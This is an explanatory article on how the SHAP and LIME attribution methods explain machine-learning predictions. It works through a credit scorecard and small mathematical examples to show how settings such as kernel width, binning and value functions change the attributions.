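# What SHAP and LIME explanations show about a model, and why models with the same scores can receive different ones

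## Models, scores and explanations made after training

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each takes a trained model and one case, such as a loan application, and gives a number to every input, such as income or a missed payment. The number is positive if the method counts the input as having raised the model's output, and negative if it counts the input as having lowered it. Both methods are widely used. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME's original publication by January 2025.

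Researchers call these numbers attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each input. It distinguishes attribution from explanation in general, which also includes examples and rules, and from causal analysis, which concerns the effect of intervening on an input.

### From features to a score, and from a score to a label

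A trained model is a function that takes a list of features and returns a number, called the score. A feature is one input, such as income, a pixel or a word. Training sets the function's internal constants so that its scores fit a collection of past cases. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a label, such as "high-risk" or "low-risk".

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, give a small example from lending. They trained a model on a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The dataset has ten features describing each borrower. After Chi and Birbil had merged three records of late payment into one, the training procedure kept five features and gave each a whole number of points:

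score = 10u + 9d + c − h − 2a

Here u is the share of the borrower's revolving credit (mostly credit cards) in use, rounded to one decimal place and capped at 1.5. The other four letters are 1 for yes and 0 for no: d for any past late payment, c for eight or more open credit lines and loans, h for at least one real-estate loan, and a for an age of 52 or over.

A hypothetical applicant aged 45 uses 60% of her credit limit, has nine open accounts and no home loan, and once paid a bill more than a month late. Her score is 6 + 9 + 1 = 16 points. In Chi and Birbil's table, the risk of serious delinquency is 26.8% for 15 to 17 points. A lender unwilling to accept a risk above 10% would label everyone with 10 points or more "high-risk", including her.

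The label discards a good deal of information about risk. Applicants with 10 and 24 points get the same label, although the table puts their risks at 14.0% and 53.4%. An attribution explains a particular output, and the choice of output matters. A past late payment always adds nine points, but its effect on estimated risk depends on the rest of the file. It takes our applicant from 7 points to 16 and raises her risk from 2.8% to 26.8%, while a borrower who moves from 0 points to 9 stays at 2.8%. Below, the applicant's score means her total points.

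### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

A reader can understand this scorecard without SHAP or LIME. Lenders like the format for that reason. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) quotes Finlay, who calls it attractive because it is "so easy to explain and use". Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) reports that the credit-scoring company FICO also cited interpretability as a reason for building its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.

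By Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the model's constants and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. The scorecard meets this test. Whether a model passes depends on its size as well as its type, and Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

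Suppose the lender replaces the card with a model that averages a thousand decision trees, each a nested series of yes-or-no tests. A loan officer could read any one test but couldn't trace the applicant's score through all of them. The lender can run a separate procedure on the finished model to get an account of its prediction for the applicant, called a post-hoc explanation. Lipton observes that this approach is attractive because the lender can keep an opaque model and whatever accuracy it brings.

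Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on tabular data with meaningful features, so the lender may be giving up legibility without gaining accuracy. She also holds that a post-hoc explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the fitted model's predictions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that includes race can imitate a tool that never receives it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions". An accurate summary can still be useful, but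 her objection limits what a reader may conclude from it about the underlying model.

### The origins of LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a model. They showed that the usual evidence, accuracy on held-out cases (those kept back from training), can mislead. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained on data without many of the irrelevant words was less accurate on the held-out messages (88.6%)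 but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). LIME calculates these weights by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs around a single case. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it is "model-agnostic", meaning it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and an image-recognition network, among others. The features in the explanation can differ from those the model uses. For an image, LIME scores patches of similar pixels, however the network processes the pixels inside them.

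By 2017 there were several such methods, and it was unclear how they were related or when to prefer one over another. Lundberg and Lee (2017) addressed this problem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They wrote that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a simpler stand-in, which they called the explanation model. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all use a stand-in of the same form. They then used the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to single out one way of setting the numbers in the stand-in. SHAP applies this rule to a prediction, with features as the players and some of them treated as absent. Like LIME, its general-purpose version only queries the model, so it works on any model. Lundberg and Lee also gave faster versions that use the structure of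 particular kinds of model, such as neural networks.

The form that LIME and SHAP share is additive: a base value plus one number per feature. With φ₀ for the base value and φ₁ to φₙ for the attributions, the explanation model is

φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. For the case under explanation every z is 1, and the expression is a plain sum. In SHAP the sum equals the model's output exactly. In LIME it generally only approximates the output, because LIME obtains its numbers by a fit.

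Lenders have long used sums like this. A scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) starts every applicant at 385 points. It subtracts 11 if the external risk estimate is 67.1 or below, adds 14 if it is above 81.3, and adjusts for the other features in the same way. These point values are the model itself and apply to every applicant, whereas SHAP and LIME produce a new set of numbers for each prediction.

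Even for a model as simple as Chi and Birbil's card, attributions differ from the points printed on it. SHAP's base value is the average output over some set of cases. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model whose features are assumed to be independent, each attribution is what the feature adds in this case minus what it adds on average. The table applies this to the applicant, using averages invented for illustration: borrowers use 30% of their credit on average, a fifth have paid late, half have eight or more accounts, 60% have a real-estate loan, and half are 52 or older.

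| Feature | Applicant | Her points | Average points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit in use | 60% | 6 | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Past late payment | yes | 9 | 1.8 | +7.2 |
| Open credit lines and loans | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Real-estate loans | none | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Age | 45 | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | | 16 | 3.7 | +12.3 |

The base value is 3.7, and 3.7 + 12.3 = 16. The card gives the applicant no points for her age or for having no home loan, yet both features receive positive attributions, because the average borrower loses points on each and she does not.

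### Three things a reader may want from an explanation

The applicant might ask why her score is 16. One answer, based on the table, is that her score is 12.3 points above the average, mostly because of the late payment. This explains the model's output in one case.

She is more likely to ask what would change the decision. Without the late payment, she would have 7 points and a low-risk label. If she paid off her cards, she would still have 10 points, and the lender would still flag her. At 52, she would have 14. She cannot read these effects directly from the attributions. For example, her age has an attribution of +1.0, but turning 52 would lower her score by 2.

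An auditor might want to know the model's mechanism, meaning the internal steps and representations that turn an input into an output. The card multiplies and adds, but a different mechanism could compute the same function. The share of credit in use takes 16 possible values after rounding and the other four features take two each, which makes 256 combinations. A programmer could store the total for each combination in a list and look it up instead of doing the arithmetic.

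Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) made similar distinctions in *Questioning the AI*, where they compiled a bank of questions that users ask of AI systems as a basis for interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The bank separates "why" the model made a prediction, "what if" the input were different, and "how" the model works, and they matched each question to the kinds of explanation that can answer it. A reader can answer all three from a one-page scorecard, but with the thousand trees, an answer to one may leave the others open.

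Researchers disagree about which of these questions SHAP and LIME answer. Liao and colleagues list feature scores for a single case under "why" alone. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) hold that post-hoc explanations concern how a model behaved, not how it functions. But they also write that LIME and SHAP weights can in some cases be read as sensitivities, meaning how far the output moves when a feature changes, which would make them answers to "what if". *Position* (2026), an essay on causality in explainable AI, places both methods under the question of how a model transforms inputs into outputs and describes them as helping to "uncover the pathways" inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. They write that the two methods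 identify which inputs matter but leave the computation linking inputs to outputs unknown.

Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their outputs in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts that fail when conditions change. But two models that agree on every possible input also fail on the same inputs, so a shortcut can make one riskier than the other only if they differ on inputs nobody has tested. For example, a credit file with three home loans and no open loans of any kind cannot occur, so two models could score it quite differently without any lender noticing. "The same behaviour" can therefore mean the same outputs on real data or the same function on all inputs, and neither guarantees the same internal steps.

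Two questions about SHAP and LIME depend on these distinctions. The first is whether an attribution accounts for the output on one case, shows how the output would change, or describes the model's mechanism. The second is whether two models with the same scores must receive the same attributions. "The same scores" may mean the same scores for only the borrowers in the lender's files, or for every combination of features someone could enter.

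## LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, around one case. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients are the attributions.

### The algorithm

Suppose a classifier gives a newsgroup message a 90% probability of being about atheism. LIME explains that score in five steps.

1. It describes the message by a list of ones and zeros, one for each distinct word, where 1 means that the word is present. The original message is all ones.
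2. It makes several thousand copies of the message and deletes a random set of words from each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the probabilities from the ones and zeros, and allows only a few words to have a coefficient other than zero.

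Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a search for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy in the form the model accepts, and z′ is the same copy as a list of ones and zeros. L adds up the squared gaps between model and surrogate over all copies, each weighted by π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original case x, and the constant σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. The term Ω penalises complexity. It is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise.

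Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by least squares. According to its documentation, the LIME package instead defaults to ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little towards zero, and offers a choice of simpler rules for selecting features.

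The surrogate can explain a prediction only in terms of the ones and zeros that mark which features are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent image patches can explain that label, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

### Text, images and tables

The three versions of LIME differ mainly in what they count as a feature and how they remove it. The package documentation gives these defaults:

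| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is "on" when | the word is present | the patch of pixels is visible | the value is in the same bin as the case |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

When LIME removes a patch from an image, it has to fill the space with something. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) list other common choices (black, a blurred version of the patch, and the patch's average colour) and show that the explanation changes with the choice.

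LIME needs a more complicated method for tables, because a number such as an age can't simply be missing. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles, so that each bin holds a quarter of the data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's only input for each feature is whether the copy's value falls in the same bin as the case's value.

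The lending scorecard from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose the quartiles for credit use are 5%, 18% and 45%, and the values LIME draws from the four bins average 2%, 10%, 30% and 78%. Our applicant uses 60% of her credit, which puts her in the top bin. For a model that adds up separate terms, the coefficient of a binned feature settles at the average contribution in the case's bin minus the average over the other bins. For her credit use, that is 7.8 points minus 1.4, or +6.4. The other four features are yes-or-no, so LIME compares her answer with the opposite one, which gives +9 for the late payment, +2 for being under 52, and +1 each for her nine accounts and for having no home loan. The surrogate's constant term is −1.6, so it predicts 17.8 points for her. This is 1.8 points above her actual score of 16 because the surrogate treats her 60% credit use as 78%, the average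 for her bin.

Because of binning, any two borrowers in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their scores differ. Two nearly identical borrowers on either side of a quartile can get quite different ones. The applicant's +6.4 is a difference between bins, so she can't use it to work out what she would gain by paying off a tenth of her credit. Binning therefore rules out a common reading of a LIME weight, given in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023), as the change in the outcome when a feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed.

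LIME also draws each feature separately, so the copies lose any correlation between features, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) and Garreau and von Luxburg point out. Some copies will describe borrowers who could not exist, and the explanation depends partly on how the model scores those copies.

### How local is "local"?

The effect of neighbourhood size is easier to see without the bins. Suppose a model has one feature, f(x) = x³ − x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. The curve has a slope of −1 there, but it rises where x is below about −0.58 or above about 0.58.

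Draw the copies from a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation s, give them equal weight, and fit a straight line. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the slope of such a line, with enough copies, equals the model's own slope averaged over the sampling distribution. The slope of this curve at any x is 3x² − 1, and the average of x² is s², so the fitted slope is

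3s² − 1

At s = 0.5 the fitted slope is −0.25. At s = 1 it is +2, so according to the explanation, raising x raises the output, although at the case itself raising x lowers it. The fitted slope approaches −1 only as s approaches zero.

The kernel width has the same effect. If the copies have a standard deviation of 1 and LIME weights them with exp(−x²/σ²), the result is the same as sampling with s² = 1/(1 + 2/σ²). A width of 0.5 gives a slope of −0.67, a width of 1 gives zero, and a width of 2 gives +1. The zero slope would suggest that the model's only feature has no influence.

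Each of these lines is correctly calculated as the best straight line for its own neighbourhood, and the user chooses the neighbourhood, often by accepting a default. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes LIME coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, defined relative to the perturbation and weighting scheme. A LIME explanation is incomplete unless those settings are reported with it.

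For tables, LIME's default neighbourhood is very wide. LIME draws copies from all over the data and uses weights to make the fit local. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default weight as exp(−m/2σ²), where m is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the case. At the documented width, a copy that differs from the case in every bin still has a weight of 0.41, against 1 for a copy that matches in every bin. As the weights become equal, each coefficient approaches the model's average output on copies in the same bin as the case minus its average output on copies outside that bin. That comparison covers the whole dataset, and only the choice of bin depends on the case. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also notes that binning before sampling makes the neighbourhood more global than local, and relies on the weights to offset this, though they offset rather little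 at the default width.

### What the coefficients converge to

A reasonable test of an explanation method is whether it gets simple models right. In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to for a linear model as the number of copies grows. They assumed normally distributed data and no penalty on the coefficients, and they measured distance between the actual values instead of between bins. Rearranged, their formula is

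coefficient of feature j = aⱼ × (mean of feature j inside the case's bin − mean outside it)

where aⱼ is the model's own coefficient, and both means give more weight to copies near the case.

If the model ignores a feature, aⱼ is zero and so is LIME's coefficient, apart from sampling noise. But the multiplier in brackets differs from feature to feature, so the sizes of LIME's coefficients are hard to compare. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a model that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both.

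With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ fell to zero. The width determines where the centre of the weighted copies lies between the average of the data and the case. If the centre falls on the midpoint of the case's bin, the mean inside the bin equals the mean outside it, and the multiplier is zero. x₁ kept a clearly non-zero coefficient, so the width wasn't small enough to collapse the whole fit. A user could not tell from this output that anything was missing.

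Garreau and von Luxburg's second paper covers the default weights. With these weights, the width no longer affects the coefficients for a linear model, so it can't reduce one to zero, but the choice of bins still can. A borrower who uses 30% of her credit falls in the third of the four bins above, where the draws average 30%. Draws from the other three bins together also average 30%, so LIME gives her credit use a coefficient of zero, although it carries a 3-point penalty on the card. In one of their experiments, moving from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients of a linear model close to zero.

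For non-linear models, the width matters even with the default weights. Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing the width could reverse the sign of a coefficient for a model trained on wine data. They recommend large widths, which avoid the range where coefficients shrink or behave erratically, and consider the default width satisfactory. This is sound advice for getting stable coefficients, but larger widths make LIME's explanation less local to the case.

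### What a good fit certifies

With each explanation, LIME reports R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs, over the weighted copies, that the surrogate reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind so they could judge how faithful the explanation is. Some practitioners draw strong conclusions from it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to models of energy systems, takes a high local R² to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well.

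The cubic example shows where this goes wrong. Its R² works out as (3s² − 1)²/(15s⁴ − 6s² + 1).

| Standard deviation s | Fitted slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 | +2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | +11 | 0.56 |

A user who compared s = 0.5 with s = 1 and kept the better fit would choose the slope with the wrong sign. The statistic measures how well a straight line fits the copies LIME drew, not whether those copies were close enough to the case or resemble real inputs. The near-perfect value at s = 0.1 is a reason to trust the slope only because the neighbourhood is also small.

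A low R² is a useful warning, but binning alone can cause it, even when the model isn't strongly curved. If the model is f(x) = x and the data are evenly spread, a surrogate that knows only whether x is in the top quarter reaches an R² of 0.56 with equal weights. If it knows only whether x is in the third quarter, R² is 0.06. A user should therefore report R² together with the sampling, width and bins that produced it, and check whether the coefficients stay similar when those settings change.

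### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run on the same case and model can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get little weight. But when Tan and colleagues explained one image twice with different random seeds, using 16,384 copies each time, the two explanations scored below 0.4 on the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical explanations.

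They traced the problem to the weights. For an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a typical copy hides about half the patches and gets a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy with a single hidden patch has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and roughly one copy in 50,000 hides one patch or none. The copies therefore contribute almost nothing to the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero. The small differences that remain depend on which copies the run drew.

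This calculation uses Euclidean distance between the lists of ones and zeros. The package documentation gives cosine distance as the default for images, and under that measure a half-hidden copy is 0.29 away from the original and keeps a weight of at least a quarter. How close the weights get to zero depends on both the distance measure and the width, so a width that suits one measure can be useless with another.

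More copies reduce sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that default tabular LIME, without the ridge penalty, converges to fixed coefficients as the number of copies grows, though the number their proof requires rises steeply for narrow widths. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable without reducing the noise, which can be seen by running LIME several times with different seeds. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures it by the average rank correlation between the explanations from each pair of runs, with the division into patches held fixed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) instead measures how well the attributions of different features stay apart over repeated runs. Its estimates changed little with the number of runs, although five runs were too few on one dataset.

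Agreement between runs shows that the sampling noise is small, but the surrogate can still be poor. For example, with enough copies, every run on the cubic at s = 1 would return +2. The energy-systems paper mistakenly treats stability near its maximum as evidence that the linear approximation works well.

Researchers also use "stability" to mean that similar cases get similar explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) separates the two meanings and calls this one regularity. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on how fast the explanation can change from one case to the next in their version of LIME. The limit loosens as the neighbourhood shrinks, and halving s doubles the permitted rate of change. A user who wants a more local explanation may have to accept one that holds for fewer cases.

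### The variants

Knab and colleagues' survey lists 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address stability. Some change how LIME draws the copies. Tan and colleagues' GLIME builds the distance weights into the sampling, so it draws nearby copies more often instead of discounting distant ones. This version converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer copies. Another version of GLIME samples close to the case without painting over patches, which changes both the answer and the noise. DLIME replaces random copies with training cases from the same cluster, and S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable result needs. Other variants change how the simple model is fitted. BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which can include prior knowledge about the coefficients, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit.

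It is hard to say which of these works best. Knab and colleagues found no code for about half of the methods. Many of the papers compared their variant only with standard LIME, and they used different measures of success. Their survey calls for a shared evaluation framework.

Researchers continue to replace parts of the procedure. *ABLE* (2025) builds the local model from pairs of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that change the model's output. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples within a ball around the case and fits a surrogate that can curve. This method, HF-LIME, had a lower prediction error than LIME and another variant, LEMON, on every dataset and classifier tested, and its error also varied less. But a curved surrogate generally has no single slope for each feature, so it lacks the short list of coefficients that makes LIME easy to read.

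## SHAP: dividing a prediction among features, some of them treated as absent

LIME explains a case by fitting a line to altered copies of it. SHAP instead subtracts the model's average output from its output for the case, and uses the Shapley value to divide the difference among the features.

### The Shapley value

In cooperative game theory, a game assigns a payoff v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition, including the empty one. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed that each player should receive the amount they add to the payoff when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join.

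Suppose a lender's model scores a borrower on two features, her late payment and her credit use, which are the players in the game. The model gives her 16 points. We take its output to be 4 points with no information about her, 10 with only her late payment, and 6 with only her credit use.

| Joining order | Late payment adds | Credit use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment, then credit use | 10 − 4 = 6 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
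| Credit use, then late payment | 16 − 6 = 10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

The two averages add up to 12, the difference between 4 and 16. Each feature adds 4 points more when it joins second, because the two reinforce each other in this model, and the averaging splits those 4 points evenly between them.

With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

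where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For two features both fractions are ½, so

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature. Ten features have 1,024 and thirty have over a billion, so general-purpose software usually works from a sample of coalitions, which introduces some sampling error. Lundberg and Lee found a way to do this with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. They proved that the regression returns the Shapley values exactly if a coalition of s features has the weight (n − 1)/[C(n,s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n,s) is the number of coalitions of size s. Their method, Kernel SHAP, differs from LIME mainly in its weights. With four features, a coalition of one has a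 weight of 0.25, a coalition of two 0.125, and a coalition of three 0.25. LIME gives less weight to copies further from the case, whereas Kernel SHAP weights a nearly empty coalition as heavily as a nearly full one. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up exactly.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Researchers often justify SHAP by a theorem about four properties, or axioms, that a fair division might have:

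- The shares add up to what the full coalition earns beyond the empty one (efficiency).
- Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share (symmetry).
- A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing (dummy).
- If we add two games together, payoff by payoff, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two (additivity).

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee restated the result for explanations with three conditions: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the case being explained get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution does not fall. They wrote that symmetry was redundant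 given these conditions.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's theorem. The model multiplies three features that are nearly always 0, and in the case being explained, all three equal 1. A rule that always adds the features in the same order meets the theorem's conditions, yet it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature a third. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) repaired the theorem by restoring a form of symmetry as a condition. The flaw in the proof doesn't affect the attributions that SHAP software computes.

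A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes the game is already defined. A model alone does not define one, because it needs a value for every feature and has no output when some are missing. To apply Shapley's formula, someone must first choose a value function, v(S), which specifies the output when only the features in S are present. The axioms do not determine this choice. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem does not justify any one method over the others, because many value functions are available and they can give very different results.

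### Three ways to fill in the missing features

All three common value functions keep the case's own values for the features in S. They differ in what they do about the rest.

| Value function | v(S) for a case x |
|---|---|
| Single baseline | the model's output when the absent features take their values from one chosen reference case |
| Marginal | the average output when the absent features take their values from each case in the background data in turn |
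| Conditional | the average output over cases that share x's values for the features in S |

The marginal version is E[f(x_S, X_rest)] and the conditional version is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Many papers call them interventional and observational. The two are equal when the features are independent, because the known features then carry no information about the absent ones.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it was hard to compute, they assumed independence and calculated the marginal version as an approximation. Papers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard in the field. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal version has become dominant and that the most widely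 used packages compute it, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also calls it the most common. A SHAP value reported without further details is probably marginal, but readers should check.

Even "marginal" can mean either drawing absent features together from real cases or drawing each one separately. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The average output is 0.5 if we draw the features together and 0.25 if we draw them separately. For a case with both features equal to 1, the model outputs 1, so the attributions must add up to 0.5 under the first scheme and 0.75 under the second. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background cases also changes the quantity being estimated.

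A single baseline takes the least computation, since each coalition needs only one run of the model, but the attributions then depend on the reference case chosen. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one. Sundararajan and Najmi see this dependence as an opportunity. A lender explaining a refusal could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on whatever she can't change, so that only the other features receive credit. For example, the applicant with 16 points on Chi and Birbil's scorecard can be compared with a borrower who is also 45, has nine accounts and no home loan, but uses 20% of her credit and has never paid late. That borrower has 3 points, so the attributions are +4 for credit use, +9 for the late payment and zero for everything else. The comparison with the average borrower, which is equally correct, gave +3.0 for credit use, +7.2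 for the late payment, and small positive amounts for age, accounts and home loans.

Even with a fixed baseline, more than one method satisfies the same four axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi compare baseline SHAP with Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that also satisfies them. Integrated Gradients moves all features together from the baseline to the case and adds up the model's slopes along the way. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and the case (5, 1), it assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while baseline SHAP assigns 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi needed further axioms, about units of measurement and rising feature values, to single out baseline SHAP.

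### A feature the model never reads

The difference between marginal and conditional SHAP is clearest when one feature duplicates another. Let the model be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it does not use x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both have a mean of 0. We want to explain the model's output of 1 for the case (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
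| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. If we know only that x₂ is 1, the marginal version draws x₁ from all the data and gets an average of 0. The conditional version draws x₁ from cases where x₂ is 1, and in those cases x₁ is 1 as well. With the two-player formula, marginal SHAP gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and conditional SHAP gives

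φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

So conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature the model never reads. The dummy axiom still holds, because it applies to the game rather than to the model. In the conditional game, adding x₂ to the empty coalition changes the coalition's value because x₂ carries information about x₁.

Weaker correlations have a smaller effect. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the case (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Marginal SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent, conditional SHAP gives 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so the values for x₂ and x₃ approach each other as ρ rises towards 1. Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535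 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received credit even though it was not an input to the model.

### Should the unread feature get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should not. They distinguish a feature of a person from the corresponding input to the model. In the world, the two features of the duplicate example move together, but we can change one of the model's inputs without changing the other, and the inputs are the only causes of the output. The effect of setting the inputs in S, while the rest vary as they normally do, is exactly the marginal average. Computing it doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another in the world. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's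 approximation was already the right quantity, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately made it worse.

Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, taking the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal SHAP came much closer to this than conditional SHAP did, on both simulated data and smartphone motion data. But that attribution is the marginal SHAP formula for a linear model, so a supporter of the conditional version would have predicted the same result. The tests show how far apart the two versions can be, not which is right, so the researchers' conclusion depends on their argument about inputs.

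*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends the conditional version. When features are correlated, marginal SHAP, like LIME on tables, runs the model on combinations of values that could never occur. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data. Each of 10,000 cases had 20 features, which were noisy readings of one hidden value. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest found every outlier. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. Marginal SHAP made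 these errors because it mixed values from different cases and so created new outliers, which could be seen in the model's outputs. Again, though, the standard of correctness favours conditional SHAP, because that standard is based on how the data were built, and a forest can detect an outlier without relying equally on all five features.

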